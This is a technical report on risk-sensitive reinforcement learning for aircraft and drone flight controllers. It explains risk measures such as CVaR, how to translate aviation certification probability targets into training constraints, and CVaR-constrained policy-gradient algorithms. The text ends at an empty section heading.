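# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for aircraft and drones: training, flight simulation and certification

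## Background: learned flight controllers and the limits of average performance

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An algorithm tries control commands, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. Standard reinforcement learning seeks the best average score. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes that goal to give bad outcomes more weight or to keep the probability of failure below a set limit. Researchers apply it to aircraft and drones because aviation safety depends on preventing rare failures, which can have almost no effect on the average score.

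### From control surfaces to traffic

A flight controller converts a desired motion into movements of the control surfaces or changes in motor speed. Engineers usually build it in layers. The inner loop compares the aircraft's measured rotation rates and attitude (its pitch, roll and yaw angles) with the commanded values, and moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to reduce the difference, often a hundred times a second or more. An outer loop holds altitude and heading by choosing the attitude that the inner loop should produce. Beyond that, a guidance layer picks the path, and collision avoidance changes the path when terrain or another aircraft is in the way. An error in the inner loop can cause the loss of the aircraft within seconds, while errors in the outer layers usually leave more time for correction.

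Researchers have tried reinforcement learning at all of these levels. In *Training Strategies for Reinforcement Learning-based Fixed-Wing UAV Flight Control System*, a learned outer loop tracks altitude and heading by issuing angle commands, while conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers stabilise the rotation rates. PID is the standard feedback law, which reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to guidance, with the learner steering a small drone along a path. *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution* surveys work on keeping airliners apart by changing their altitude or heading.

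Some designs do not split guidance and control into separate layers. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone on which one small network does both and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone beat three human world champions at a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi. TU Delft's MAVLab, which developed it, confirms in *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* that it now trains these networks with reinforcement learning. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a fixed-wing interceptor whose controller maps filtered camera observations directly to actuator commands. The controller was trained in simulation and then intercepted manoeuvring targets in real flight.

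Fighter programmes keep AI agents separate from flight-critical software. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab has flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E for around two years and has a training facility for reinforcement learning agents. Such agents run in the aircraft's mission software, which is separate from its flight-critical functions. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, reports that an AI agent has flown a standard F-16 whose core software was unchanged. The pilot can take back control with a switch. The announcement does not name the method used to train the agent.

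An experiment in *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, shows how much a learned outer layer can depend on the conventional one beneath it. Its developers trained a policy on an F-16 model only, froze it, and had it fly four other fighter types. It won 45.5% of engagements when each type used its own inner-loop settings, and 13.2% when every type used the F-16's. These are aggregate figures from a single archived experiment, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but a control engineer would expect the policy to do worse with another aircraft's settings.

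### What classical control offers, and where it runs out

The case for a learned inner loop is weak for an ordinary aircraft in ordinary conditions, because a designer with a good model of the aircraft can write down a feedback law and prove it stable for that model. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* that where a nominal model exists, learning the basic controller "adds an unnecessary learning problem". They keep a model-based controller for stabilisation and use reinforcement learning only to correct for the model's errors.

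The case for learned flight controllers rests on situations where engineers lack a reliable model of the aircraft. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) write in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* that loss of control in flight is a leading cause of accidents in commercial aviation, and that after a failure on board engineers can have little confidence in the aircraft model, just when the controller has to adapt fast. Gavra and van Kampen (2024) add in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that such accidents are not falling as quickly as accidents overall. Spins also involve difficult dynamics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), a learned controller takes over a simulated aircraft after 30 seconds of spinning. A good model is also expensive to build, and a novel airframe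 has no flight record to base one on.

Classical control also offers ways to handle these problems. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their parameters in flight, date back to tests on the X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s. As Raguse and colleagues note, the guarantees for these controllers typically assume that the unknown quantities stay constant or change slowly, which limits the controllers' use when the dynamics change quickly. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, a more recent method, relies less on a model and has handled faults, but synchronising its sensors is difficult.

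Hybrid controllers are meant to combine the strengths of learned and classical control. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), the learned part anticipates the manoeuvre, and a classical sliding-mode controller corrects deviations and supplies the stability guarantee. Balancing the two takes careful tuning.

Controllers can also learn in flight on a real aircraft. In 2022 and 2023, Konatala and colleagues flew a Cessna Citation II business jet with a controller that began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no prior training, and learned to track pitch or roll rates during the trial. It met the design specifications in 16 of 21 trials. All five failures occurred in the first ten trials, and in two of those failures the controller had estimated the model's parameters with the wrong sign. The controller kept learning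 throughout each of the last eleven trials, all of which succeeded.

### Learning to hold a pitch angle

In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) set up a task in which a controller follows commanded pitch, roll and sideslip angles on a simulated Citation. Every basic term can be illustrated with pitch alone, where the controller might have to raise the nose to 10°, hold it there, then lower it to 5°.

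The *state* is everything about the aircraft that affects what happens next, including airspeed, altitude, angles and rotation rates. The controller usually receives only part of it. Here it receives the pitch error, the pitch rate and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The *action* is an elevator deflection between −17° and 15°. The *policy* is the rule that maps these inputs to an action, in this case a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons.

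After each time step, the simulator gives a *reward*. In the pitch-only version, the reward is 0 for perfect tracking and falls in proportion to the error, to a minimum of −1 for errors of 30° or more. An *episode* lasts 30 seconds at 100 steps a second, or 3,000 steps. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so it lies between −3,000 and 0.

During training, most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ to keep the sums bounded, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. Seres and colleagues use γ = 0.99, a common choice. At 100 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for 37% of its value, and one five seconds away for less than 1%. If a stall takes ten seconds to develop, its penalty has almost no weight at the moment of the elevator command that starts it.

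The *value function* gives the expected discounted return from a given situation. For a state s and an action a, with the policy in charge from then on,

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E denotes the average over everything random. Nobody can compute this directly for an aircraft, so the algorithm trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate it. The critic learns from its own next prediction. Say it predicts −9.0 for the current state and action. The aircraft then earns a reward of −0.1 and reaches a state for which the critic predicts −8.0. The better-informed estimate is −0.1 + 0.99 × (−8.0) = −8.02, so training nudges the first prediction up towards that number. Over hundreds of thousands of such steps the predictions become roughly consistent with one another and with the rewards.

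The policy network, or *actor*, trains at the same time as the critic. In the versions that Gavra and van Kampen describe, the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's commands to explore, stores each step in a memory, and adjusts the actor to raise the critic's score for its actions. Because a critic tends to overestimate the value of the policy's actions, the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. This is *actor-critic* training, which Raguse and colleagues find especially common in work on fixed-wing flight, in algorithms such as DDPG, PPO and SAC. PPO uses its critic a little differently, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In all of these algorithms, an error in the critic can cause an error in the policy.

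### What an average hides

The problem comes from the expectation, E, in the value function. The critic estimates the average return, and the actor is trained to increase that average. Below are the returns of two invented controllers, each flying ten episodes of the pitch task, listed from worst to best.

| Flight | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | −137 | −480 (stall) |
| 2 | −130 | −90 |
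| 3 | −128 | −85 |
| 4 | −125 | −83 |
| 5 | −120 | −81 |
| 6 | −118 | −80 |
| 7 | −115 | −78 |
| 8 | −112 | −76 |
| 9 | −110 | −75 |
| 10 (best) | −105 | −72 |
| **Average** | **−120** | **−120** |

Controller A tracks loosely and never stalls. Controller B tracks more tightly on nine flights but stalls on the tenth, where it loses about 400 points during roughly four seconds of large pitch error. Their average scores are equal, so ordinary training, which is *risk-neutral* and compares only averages, favors neither. It would favor B if B scored one point more on each of its normal flights.

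The distribution of returns distinguishes A from B, and it is usually summarized with quantiles. The τ-quantile is the smallest return such that at least a fraction τ of flights score at or below it. The 0.5-quantile, or median, is −120 for A and −81 for B, which makes B look much better. The 0.1-quantile is −137 for A and −480 for B, because it is low enough to capture the stall in B's *tail*, the end of the distribution that contains the worst flights. At τ = 0.2 the quantiles are −130 and −90, which no longer reflect the stall. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages the worst outcomes. The average over the worst two flights is −133.5 for A and −285 for B, which does reflect the stall.

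One stall in ten flights is far too many for an aircraft, but rarer failures are even harder to see in an average. If B stalled once in 10,000 flights and lost the same 400 points each time, the stalls would lower its average by only 0.04 points, and a trivial gain in tracking would outweigh them. Designers often respond by penalizing stalls much more heavily, but a penalty doesn't limit how often stalls happen, as a chance constraint does. The penalty also has no effect until a stall occurs in training. Seres and colleagues trained each controller for 250 episodes, and a policy that stalls once in 10,000 flights has about a one in forty chance of stalling at all in that many.

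In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) describe considering only the mean as a key limitation of the risk-neutral approach. The traditional alternative for safety-critical systems is the worst-case approach, which assumes that disturbances stay within fixed bounds and chooses the policy with the lowest cost under the worst disturbances within those bounds. They say this approach has served aerospace very well. But it requires knowing the bounds, and the resulting policy may be too cautious to use. Risk-averse methods fall between the two approaches, giving bad outcomes extra weight without planning only for the worst case.

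### Gusts and ignorance

The return of the next flight is uncertain partly because gusts and sensor noise vary randomly, even between flights that start identically. Training cannot remove this variation. Seres and colleagues call it intrinsic uncertainty, and they include the effect of anything the controller cannot observe, such as airspeed, which their controller does not receive. The force from a given elevator deflection grows with the square of airspeed, so the elevator has less than half the effect at 60 metres per second that it has at 90. A policy without an airspeed reading cannot predict that difference. Adding the reading would make most of it predictable, so what counts as randomness depends partly on which sensors the designer chooses.

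The other source is what Seres and colleagues call parametric uncertainty, which arises from the learner's limited experience. Training that consists mostly of moderate pitch commands seldom takes the aircraft near a stall, so the critic's estimates for near-stall states are extrapolated from gentler flying. More training in those states would reduce this uncertainty if the simulator represents stalls correctly. Otherwise, more simulated flights would lower the critic's estimated uncertainty without correcting its error.

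A common technique, *domain randomisation*, turns uncertainty about one aircraft into random variation across many. The designer does not know the real aircraft's exact aerodynamics, so the simulator draws different values for each episode. Raguse and colleagues point out that a policy without memory can become conservative as a result, because it has to cope with the whole range at once. A policy that receives a short history of observations can infer which variant it is flying and adapt.

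Seres and colleagues argue that safe control hardly needs to distinguish highly random states from unexplored ones, because a cautious policy should avoid both. This is a sensible rule for flying, but it works only if the critic's estimates become more uncertain where data are missing, and standard training does not force them to. A critic with no data from near-stall flight may predict a narrow range of good returns there, and a risk-averse policy would then treat near-stall flight as safe.

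## Stating the safety requirement as a risk measure or a probability limit

Before training a controller to limit losses on its worst flights, a designer has to decide which outcomes count as bad, how bad they may get and how often they may happen. Aviation authorities set the allowed frequency as a probability per flight hour, whereas risk-sensitive training usually uses a number that summarises the losses of many short simulated episodes. Converting a requirement from one form to the other can lose its original meaning.

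### Severity classes and probability targets

Airworthiness practice starts from *failure conditions*, which are aircraft states caused by failures or errors, taking into account the weather and the phase of flight. The applicant classifies each condition by severity, which determines the maximum probability allowed for it. For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines the severity classes.

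| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few people seriously or fatally injured | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

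The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure as a share of an overall limit. The goal for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA treats meeting the probability limit as some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence of compliance, and also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. The rule excludes an aeroplane's inherent stall behaviour but covers any system the aeroplane relies on to meet the stall requirements, so it would cover a learned controller used for that purpose.

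European drone rules base their safety requirements on the operation. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), a drone operation should cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for mid-air collisions is one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly keep aircraft apart themselves, and one per billion where air traffic control does. Each operation then receives a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. Riskier operations receive a higher SAIL, which permits a lower rate of *loss of control*, a state that no contingency procedure can handle or whose outcome "highly relies on providence".

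For the two highest levels, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025) sets these maximum probabilities per flight hour:

| Level | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL V | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SAIL VI | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |

The failure classes for drones have the same names as those for aeroplanes but different meanings. A drone failure is catastrophic if it is likely to kill even one person, and only hazardous if the drone is lost but nobody is likely to die. For SAIL IV, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) uses only the rate of loss of control, about 10⁻⁴ per hour from all causes and 10⁻⁵ from technical causes. The first figure is consistent with the target for deaths on the ground if at most one loss of control in 100 kills someone. Applicants need a calculation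 only if a qualitative assessment is inconclusive.

In its summary of the consultation on the SAIL V and VI targets, EASA records complaints that the thresholds were arbitrary. The complaints have some merit, since even the aeroplane figure rests on a round guess of 100 failure conditions. But the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ hardly matters yet for a learned controller, because both are far below any failure rate that engineers could measure in ordinary training. Both sets of drone guidance also exclude AI from their scope, so they indicate how safe a learned controller would have to be but provide no accepted way to demonstrate it. Engineers can't look up a failure rate for design errors, so the authorities rely mainly on assurance levels for those.

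### From episodes to flight hours

MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that the official unit is the mean probability of the failure condition per flight, over the life of the aircraft, divided by the mean flight length. An episode of T seconds with failure probability p therefore corresponds to 3,600p/T failures per hour.

If episodes fail independently, a controller that fails in 1% of its 30-second episodes has about a 70% chance of failing within an hour. An hour contains 120 such episodes, and the chance of completing all of them without a failure is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30.

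A target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows a failure probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per 30-second episode, and 10⁻⁹ per hour allows 8.3 × 10⁻¹². For a controller that acts 100 times a second, 10⁻⁹ per hour comes to less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per step.

This arithmetic assumes that the episodes resemble ordinary flight, which training episodes often don't. A designer may start every episode in a severe upset to give the controller practice. If such upsets occur once in 1,000 flight hours and the controller fails in 1% of them, they contribute 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, far below 70%. But the calculation now depends on the upset rate, which has to come from operating data or an accepted source. An appendix to the FAA guidance lists accepted probabilities for environmental factors and flight conditions. Without such a rate, a designer cannot compare a failure rate per episode with any official target.

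### Limits on probability and on expected cost

A *chance constraint* sets a maximum probability δ for an unsafe event. It can apply to each step separately or to the flight as a whole:

P(unsafe at step t) ≤ δ, for every step t

P(unsafe at one or more steps) ≤ δ

These can differ greatly. Suppose a controller is unsafe with probability 10⁻⁴ at every step of a 3,000-step flight. If the unsafe steps all fall in flights that are unsafe from start to finish, one flight in 10,000 is affected. If each affected flight has a single 100-step excursion, 0.3% of flights are affected, and if each has a single unsafe step, 30% are. A per-step limit alone does not distinguish these cases, so a designer who needs a guarantee for the whole flight has to assume the 30% case and set the per-step limit to the probability permitted per flight divided by the number of steps.

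A guarantee that multiplies over steps weakens just as quickly. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, limit the CVaR of the system's distance from a safe set at every step. With a 5% tail level, the system is guaranteed to stay within the permitted distance for T steps with probability at least 0.95ᵀ. After 100 steps this lower bound is 0.6%, which is too low to be useful, though the true probability may be much higher.

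An *expected-cost constraint* limits an average. Each step has a safety cost c, and the designer requires

E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

If the cost is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at failure, the expected cost is the failure probability. Wang and Chapman class probability limits as risk-neutral because a probability is the average of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. If the cost instead counts unsafe steps, the expected cost is the same whether one flight in 100 has a single unsafe step or one flight in 10,000 has 100 of them. A limit on the expected cost still caps the probability of at least one unsafe step, because that probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps.

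Discounting removes that protection. At the discount factor used for the pitch task, a policy could become unsafe ten seconds into every flight and still meet a limit of d = 0.01. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves discounting out of its chance-constrained problem because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

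### Measures of the loss

A risk measure turns the distribution of the loss L into one number. In this report, α is the fraction of worst episodes, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Chow and colleagues, and Samuelson and Yang, instead use α for the confidence level, which would be 0.95 for the same tail. Putting 0.05 into their formulas gives the average over the worst 95% of episodes, which is close to the ordinary mean.

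The oldest approach adds a *variance penalty* to the mean, with a weight λ that the designer picks:

E[L] + λ · Var(L)

*Exponential utility* gives large losses exponentially more weight:

(1/β) · ln E[ exp(βL) ]

A larger β means more caution. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) shows by series expansion that, for small β, the risk measure is approximately E[L] + (β/2) · Var(L). The two approaches therefore nearly agree when losses vary little.

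*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the 1 − α quantile of L, the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α. Requiring VaR to be at most z is the same as requiring P(L > z) ≤ α, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint.

*Conditional value at risk* averages the worst fraction α. Training algorithms mostly use the formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(L) = minimum over s of { s + (1/α) · E[ max(L − s, 0) ] }

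The formula is useful because minimizing over s identifies the tail, so it doesn't have to be found first. The minimizing s is the VaR. Controller B from the background section has ten losses, which are 480, 90, 85 and seven smaller ones. With α = 0.2, the expression is 289.5 at s = 80 and 340 at s = 200. Its minimum, reached anywhere between s = 85 and s = 90, is 285, the average loss of the worst two flights.

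*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) combines the exponential with a tail level:

EVaR(L) = minimum over t > 0 of { (1/t) · ln( E[ exp(tL) ] / α ) }

It is never smaller than CVaR at the same α.

The *Wang transform*, named after the actuary Shaun Wang, computes the mean loss from distorted probabilities. For each loss level x, it replaces the probability u that L exceeds x with Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A positive λ gives bad outcomes more weight, and a negative λ gives them less, which makes the policy risk-seeking.

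Here are all of these for the two invented controllers, whose average losses were equal:

| Measure | Controller A (never stalls) | Controller B (stalls once in ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 120 | 120 |
| Mean plus variance penalty, λ = 0.005 | 120 | 192 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | 120 | 265 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 128 | 85 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 133.5 | 285 |
| EVaR, α = 0.2 | 135 | 426 |
| Wang transform, λ = 0.75 | 127 | 201 |

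Only VaR ranks B as safer, because the stall lies beyond the quantile. (With just ten flights, this definition gives the third-worst loss, 85, whereas the 0.2-quantile of the returns gave the second-worst, 90. Both minimise the CVaR formula.) The second and third rows use matching weights, so by the series expansion they should agree. They do for A but are far apart for B, because the expansion fails when there is a single loss of 480 among losses of about 80.

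### Coherent measures

Mathematicians working on financial risk proposed four properties that a sensible measure ρ should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has all four. Wang and Chapman argue that these properties also make sense for autonomous systems.

- Monotonicity: if one controller's loss is never larger than another's, its risk is not larger either.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂), so combining two sources of loss creates no extra risk.
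- Translation equivariance: adding a fixed loss a to every episode raises the risk by exactly a.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.

The variance penalty fails monotonicity, which is the most serious failure for a flight controller. In Wang and Chapman's example, one loss is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so it is always lower than a second loss fixed at 1.2. With λ = 4, the first scores 0 + 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 and the second scores 1.2, so the measure ranks the controller that is always worse as the better one. In training, this could reward a policy for flying badly in calm air, since that brings its losses there closer to its losses in rough air. Penalising only losses above the mean avoids the problem, and with a suitable weight the result is a coherent risk measure.

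Exponential utility is not positively homogeneous, so doubling the losses does not exactly double the risk. For a loss of 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.8, and β = 1, the risk is about 1.865. Doubling the losses gives about 3.81, slightly more than twice 1.865. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the units of the reward, and a designer who rescales the reward without adjusting β changes how cautious the controller is.

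VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a total loss can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. For example, suppose a stall and an overspeed are independent hazards, each with a 4% probability of causing a loss of 100 points. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each alone is zero, but the probability of at least one is 7.8%, so the VaR of the total is 100. Each hazard can therefore meet a VaR limit that the two together violate. With CVaR, the separate risks are 80 each and the combined risk is 103, which is below their sum of 160. Airworthiness practice deals with this problem by dividing the risk budget among 100 failure conditions.

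CVaR, EVaR and the Wang transform with positive λ are all coherent. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) uses a practical interpretation of coherence, in which CVaR is the highest average loss under any reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. A controller with an acceptable CVaR at α = 0.05 would therefore still have an acceptable average loss if the simulator had understated the probability of bad outcomes by a factor of 20. To keep the CVaR itself acceptable when the simulator may understate probabilities by up to a factor of K, the designer can use α/K in place of α. These guarantees cover only outcomes that the simulator can produce, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. A simulator that cannot produce stalls therefore gives no protection against them at any α.

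### From CVaR to a chance constraint

A limit on CVaR can guarantee a limit on probability if the loss measures how far a flight goes past a safety limit. Let Y be the highest angle of attack during the flight minus the permitted maximum, so that Y is positive only when the flight is unsafe. If the CVaR of Y at level α is at or below zero, then the probability of an unsafe flight, P(Y > 0), is at most α.

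CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all tail levels from 0 to α. Each of those is at least as large as the VaR at α, so CVaR ≥ VaR. If CVaR ≤ 0, then VaR ≤ 0. By the definition of VaR, P(Y ≤ VaR) ≥ 1 − α, so P(Y ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

The reverse fails because a chance constraint doesn't limit the size of a violation. Suppose 1% of flights exceed the angle limit by 10° and all others stay 1° below it. At α = 0.05 the chance constraint holds easily. The worst 5% of flights consist of the 1% that violate the limit and another 4% with a margin of 1°, so

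CVaR = (0.01 × 10 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.2

and the CVaR requirement fails. If the violations were only 2°, CVaR would be −0.4 and the same controller would pass. So the CVaR version is stricter, and how much stricter depends on how bad the violations are. This suits a hazard that gets worse by degrees, such as excess load on a wing. For hitting the ground, where the depth of the violation means nothing, the extra caution buys little.

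Many designers set Y to zero in every safe state and to the distance from the safe region otherwise, so Y is never negative. Samuelson and Yang prove that the CVaR of this loss is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. No controller can meet that condition when gusts are unbounded. They instead allow the CVaR to be a small positive distance, and suggest shrinking the safe region by the same distance to compensate.

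### How much a rare crash weighs

Suppose a crash has loss C and probability p, where p is smaller than α and no outcome is worse. The crash adds pC to the average loss. It makes up a share p/α of the tail, so it adds pC/α to CVaR, which is 1/α times as much. At α = 0.05, a crash therefore counts 20 times as much in CVaR as in the average, whether it happens once in 100 flights or once in a billion.

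For the controller that stalls once in 10,000 flights, that raises the penalty for stalls from 0.04 to 0.8 points. Improving the other bad flights by one point more than offsets this, so risk-averse training at this level mostly improves flights that are bad in ordinary ways.

The designer can raise C. If losses are never negative, requiring CVaR to be at most d also limits p to at most αd/C. Suppose d is 200, a realistic value for the pitch task, and the target is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per episode. C would then have to be 120 million points, in a task where a normal flight loses about 100. The inequality is correct, but verifying the CVaR would still require estimating the probability of an event that happens once in 12 million episodes.

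Other measures have no cap of 1/α, which isn't clearly an advantage. For a loss that is C in a crash and zero otherwise, EVaR at α = 0.05 is about 0.40C when the crash probability is 10⁻⁴ and still about 0.17C when it is 10⁻⁹. Making the aircraft 100,000 times safer reduces the measured risk by little more than half, so EVaR would be a poor way to state a numerical target. The Wang transform with λ = 0.75 multiplies the weight of the same crash by about 15 at a probability of 10⁻⁴ and by 77 at 10⁻⁹.

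### Choosing a formulation, and common mistakes

A chance constraint over the whole flight comes closest to what the authorities ask for, and δ can be calculated from the official target once the exposure is known. This constraint suits hazards with a clear failure state. CVaR is better where severity matters, and an engineer can explain α to a reviewer in plain terms. A variance penalty is reasonable for tracking quality in normal flight, where deviations in either direction are unwelcome but not catastrophic.

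Exponential utility is attractive mainly because it is easier to compute with. The best action under it depends on the past only through the current state, while under CVaR it generally also depends on the loss so far. Wang and Chapman report an earlier comparison on a simulated stormwater system with two state variables, where exponential utility took 10 minutes on 30 cores and CVaR took 136 hours. The code wasn't written for speed, and reinforcement learning approximates these calculations, so the ratio would probably be different for a flight controller. Variance is also hard to optimize. Prashanth and Fu note that finding the best policy for a mix of mean and variance is NP-hard even with a perfect model, so no efficient exact method is known.

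CVaR is also *time-inconsistent*. A policy that minimises the CVaR of the whole flight, calculated at take-off, may no longer minimise it when recalculated ten minutes later, with some of the uncertainty resolved. The designer can commit to the take-off plan or apply a risk measure at each step. Nesting CVaR step by step restores consistency, but the result is no longer the average of the worst 5% of flights and is hard to explain in plain words.

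Any of these measures can go into the objective or into a constraint. Prashanth and Fu favour constraints, because the limit usually has a meaning outside the algorithm, whereas a weight such as β or λ has to be tuned. This seems right for safety, because an objective trades risk against performance at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in tracking can always offset some added risk.

The most common mistake is probably setting the tail level α far above the failure probability that the target allows. With α = 0.05 and 30-second episodes, the tail's probability is 600,000 times the failure probability per episode allowed by a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 6 billion times that allowed by 10⁻⁹. A good CVaR at that level is evidence about moderately bad flights, and it could stay good while the crash rate rose a thousandfold.

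A reward that omits the hazard is worse, because no choice of α can fix it. The reward in the pitch task depends only on tracking error, so a low CVaR means only that the controller rarely tracks badly. A stall counts only through the tracking error it causes, and a flight that exceeds the wing's load limit while tracking perfectly would have no loss at all. Ending the episode at a crash can even make a crash score better than a completed flight. If every step adds to the loss and the crash itself has no penalty, an aircraft that loses 0.04 points per step and crashes after ten seconds finishes with a loss of 40. That is lower than the loss on any of the twenty flights of controllers A and B, so a risk-averse algorithm would count it among the safest.

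## Training a policy to improve its worst flights

A *policy gradient* algorithm runs a batch of flights and adjusts the network to make the commands from high-scoring flights more likely. The simplest way to train for a better CVaR is to use this kind of algorithm on only the worst flights in each batch. This works in principle, but it discards most of the data and can fail to learn anything early in training.

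### The gradient of CVaR

During training the policy picks its commands at random, with probabilities π(a|s) that depend on the network's weights θ. The probability of a whole flight is the product of these probabilities and of the probabilities with which the aircraft and the air respond. Only the policy's part depends on θ, so the derivative of the flight's log-probability is

g = sum over all steps of ∇ log π(a|s)

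For each flight, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's commands with respect to its parameters θ. An algorithm can compute g without a model of the aircraft. Moving θ along g makes that flight's commands more likely. The gradient of the average return is the average of R · g over flights, where R is each flight's return.

For CVaR, the starting point is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, written here for returns:

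CVaR(R) = maximum over y of { y − (1/α) · E[ max(y − R, 0) ] }

The maximising y is the α-quantile of the returns, q. At a maximum, a small change in y has no first-order effect, so the derivative can treat q as a constant even though it shifts when the policy changes. That leaves only flights at or below q:

∇CVaR = (1/α) · E[ (R − q) · g, counting only flights with R ≤ q ]

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, introduced the version that works from samples. Each update has five steps:

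1. Fly N episodes with the current policy and add up each return.
2. Sort the returns and take the one ranked αN from the bottom as the estimate of q.
3. Discard every flight above it.
4. Multiply each remaining flight's g by R − q, add up the results and divide by αN.
5. Move θ a small step in that direction, then fly a new batch.

For the ten flights of the invented controller B, with α = 0.2, the estimate of q is −90 and two flights remain. The stall, at −480, has a weight of −390, and the flight at −90 has a weight of zero. The update therefore only makes the stall flight's commands less likely. No weight is ever positive in this basic version, so the policy learns only which commands to avoid.

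### Adding a limit on CVaR

A designer who has a limit d in mind can put it into the training problem. Chow and colleagues minimise the average loss subject to CVaR(D) ≤ d, where D is a safety cost that the simulator adds up separately, such as degrees above the permitted angle of attack. They combine the two into one expression:

E[L] + λ · ( ν + (1/α) · E[ max(D − ν, 0) ] − d )

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as a price on exceeding the limit. The auxiliary threshold ν takes the place of s in the CVaR formula. After each batch the algorithm updates three things:

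- The threshold ν moves up if more than a fraction α of the flights reach or exceed it, and down if fewer do. With α = 0.05 and 8 flights out of 100 above ν, it moves up. It settles at the VaR of D.
- The policy follows the ordinary gradient of the average loss plus the tail gradient of D, which uses only flights at or above ν and has a weight of λ/α.
- The multiplier λ rises in proportion to the excess if the estimated CVaR is above d. If the CVaR is below d, λ falls, but never below zero.

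The step sizes make ν the fastest of the three and λ the slowest, so each quantity adjusts while the slower ones barely move. The designer no longer has to guess how heavily to weight safety, because λ adjusts until the limit holds or the price reaches its cap. (If it reaches the cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues.)

Chow and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. An aircraft's state is continuous, so it doesn't satisfy the first assumption. The proof also guarantees convergence only if training continues forever, so the policy can exceed the limit during a real run and when the run stops.

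*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) builds the same multiplier into PPO, with the limit on the CVaR of the return itself. In simulated robot-control tasks, the resulting policies earned competitive rewards and were more robust to disturbances than the alternatives. However, the algorithm also resets the limit during training according to recent returns, which may help learning but means that the final limit is not a requirement the designer stated in advance.

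### Five flights out of a hundred

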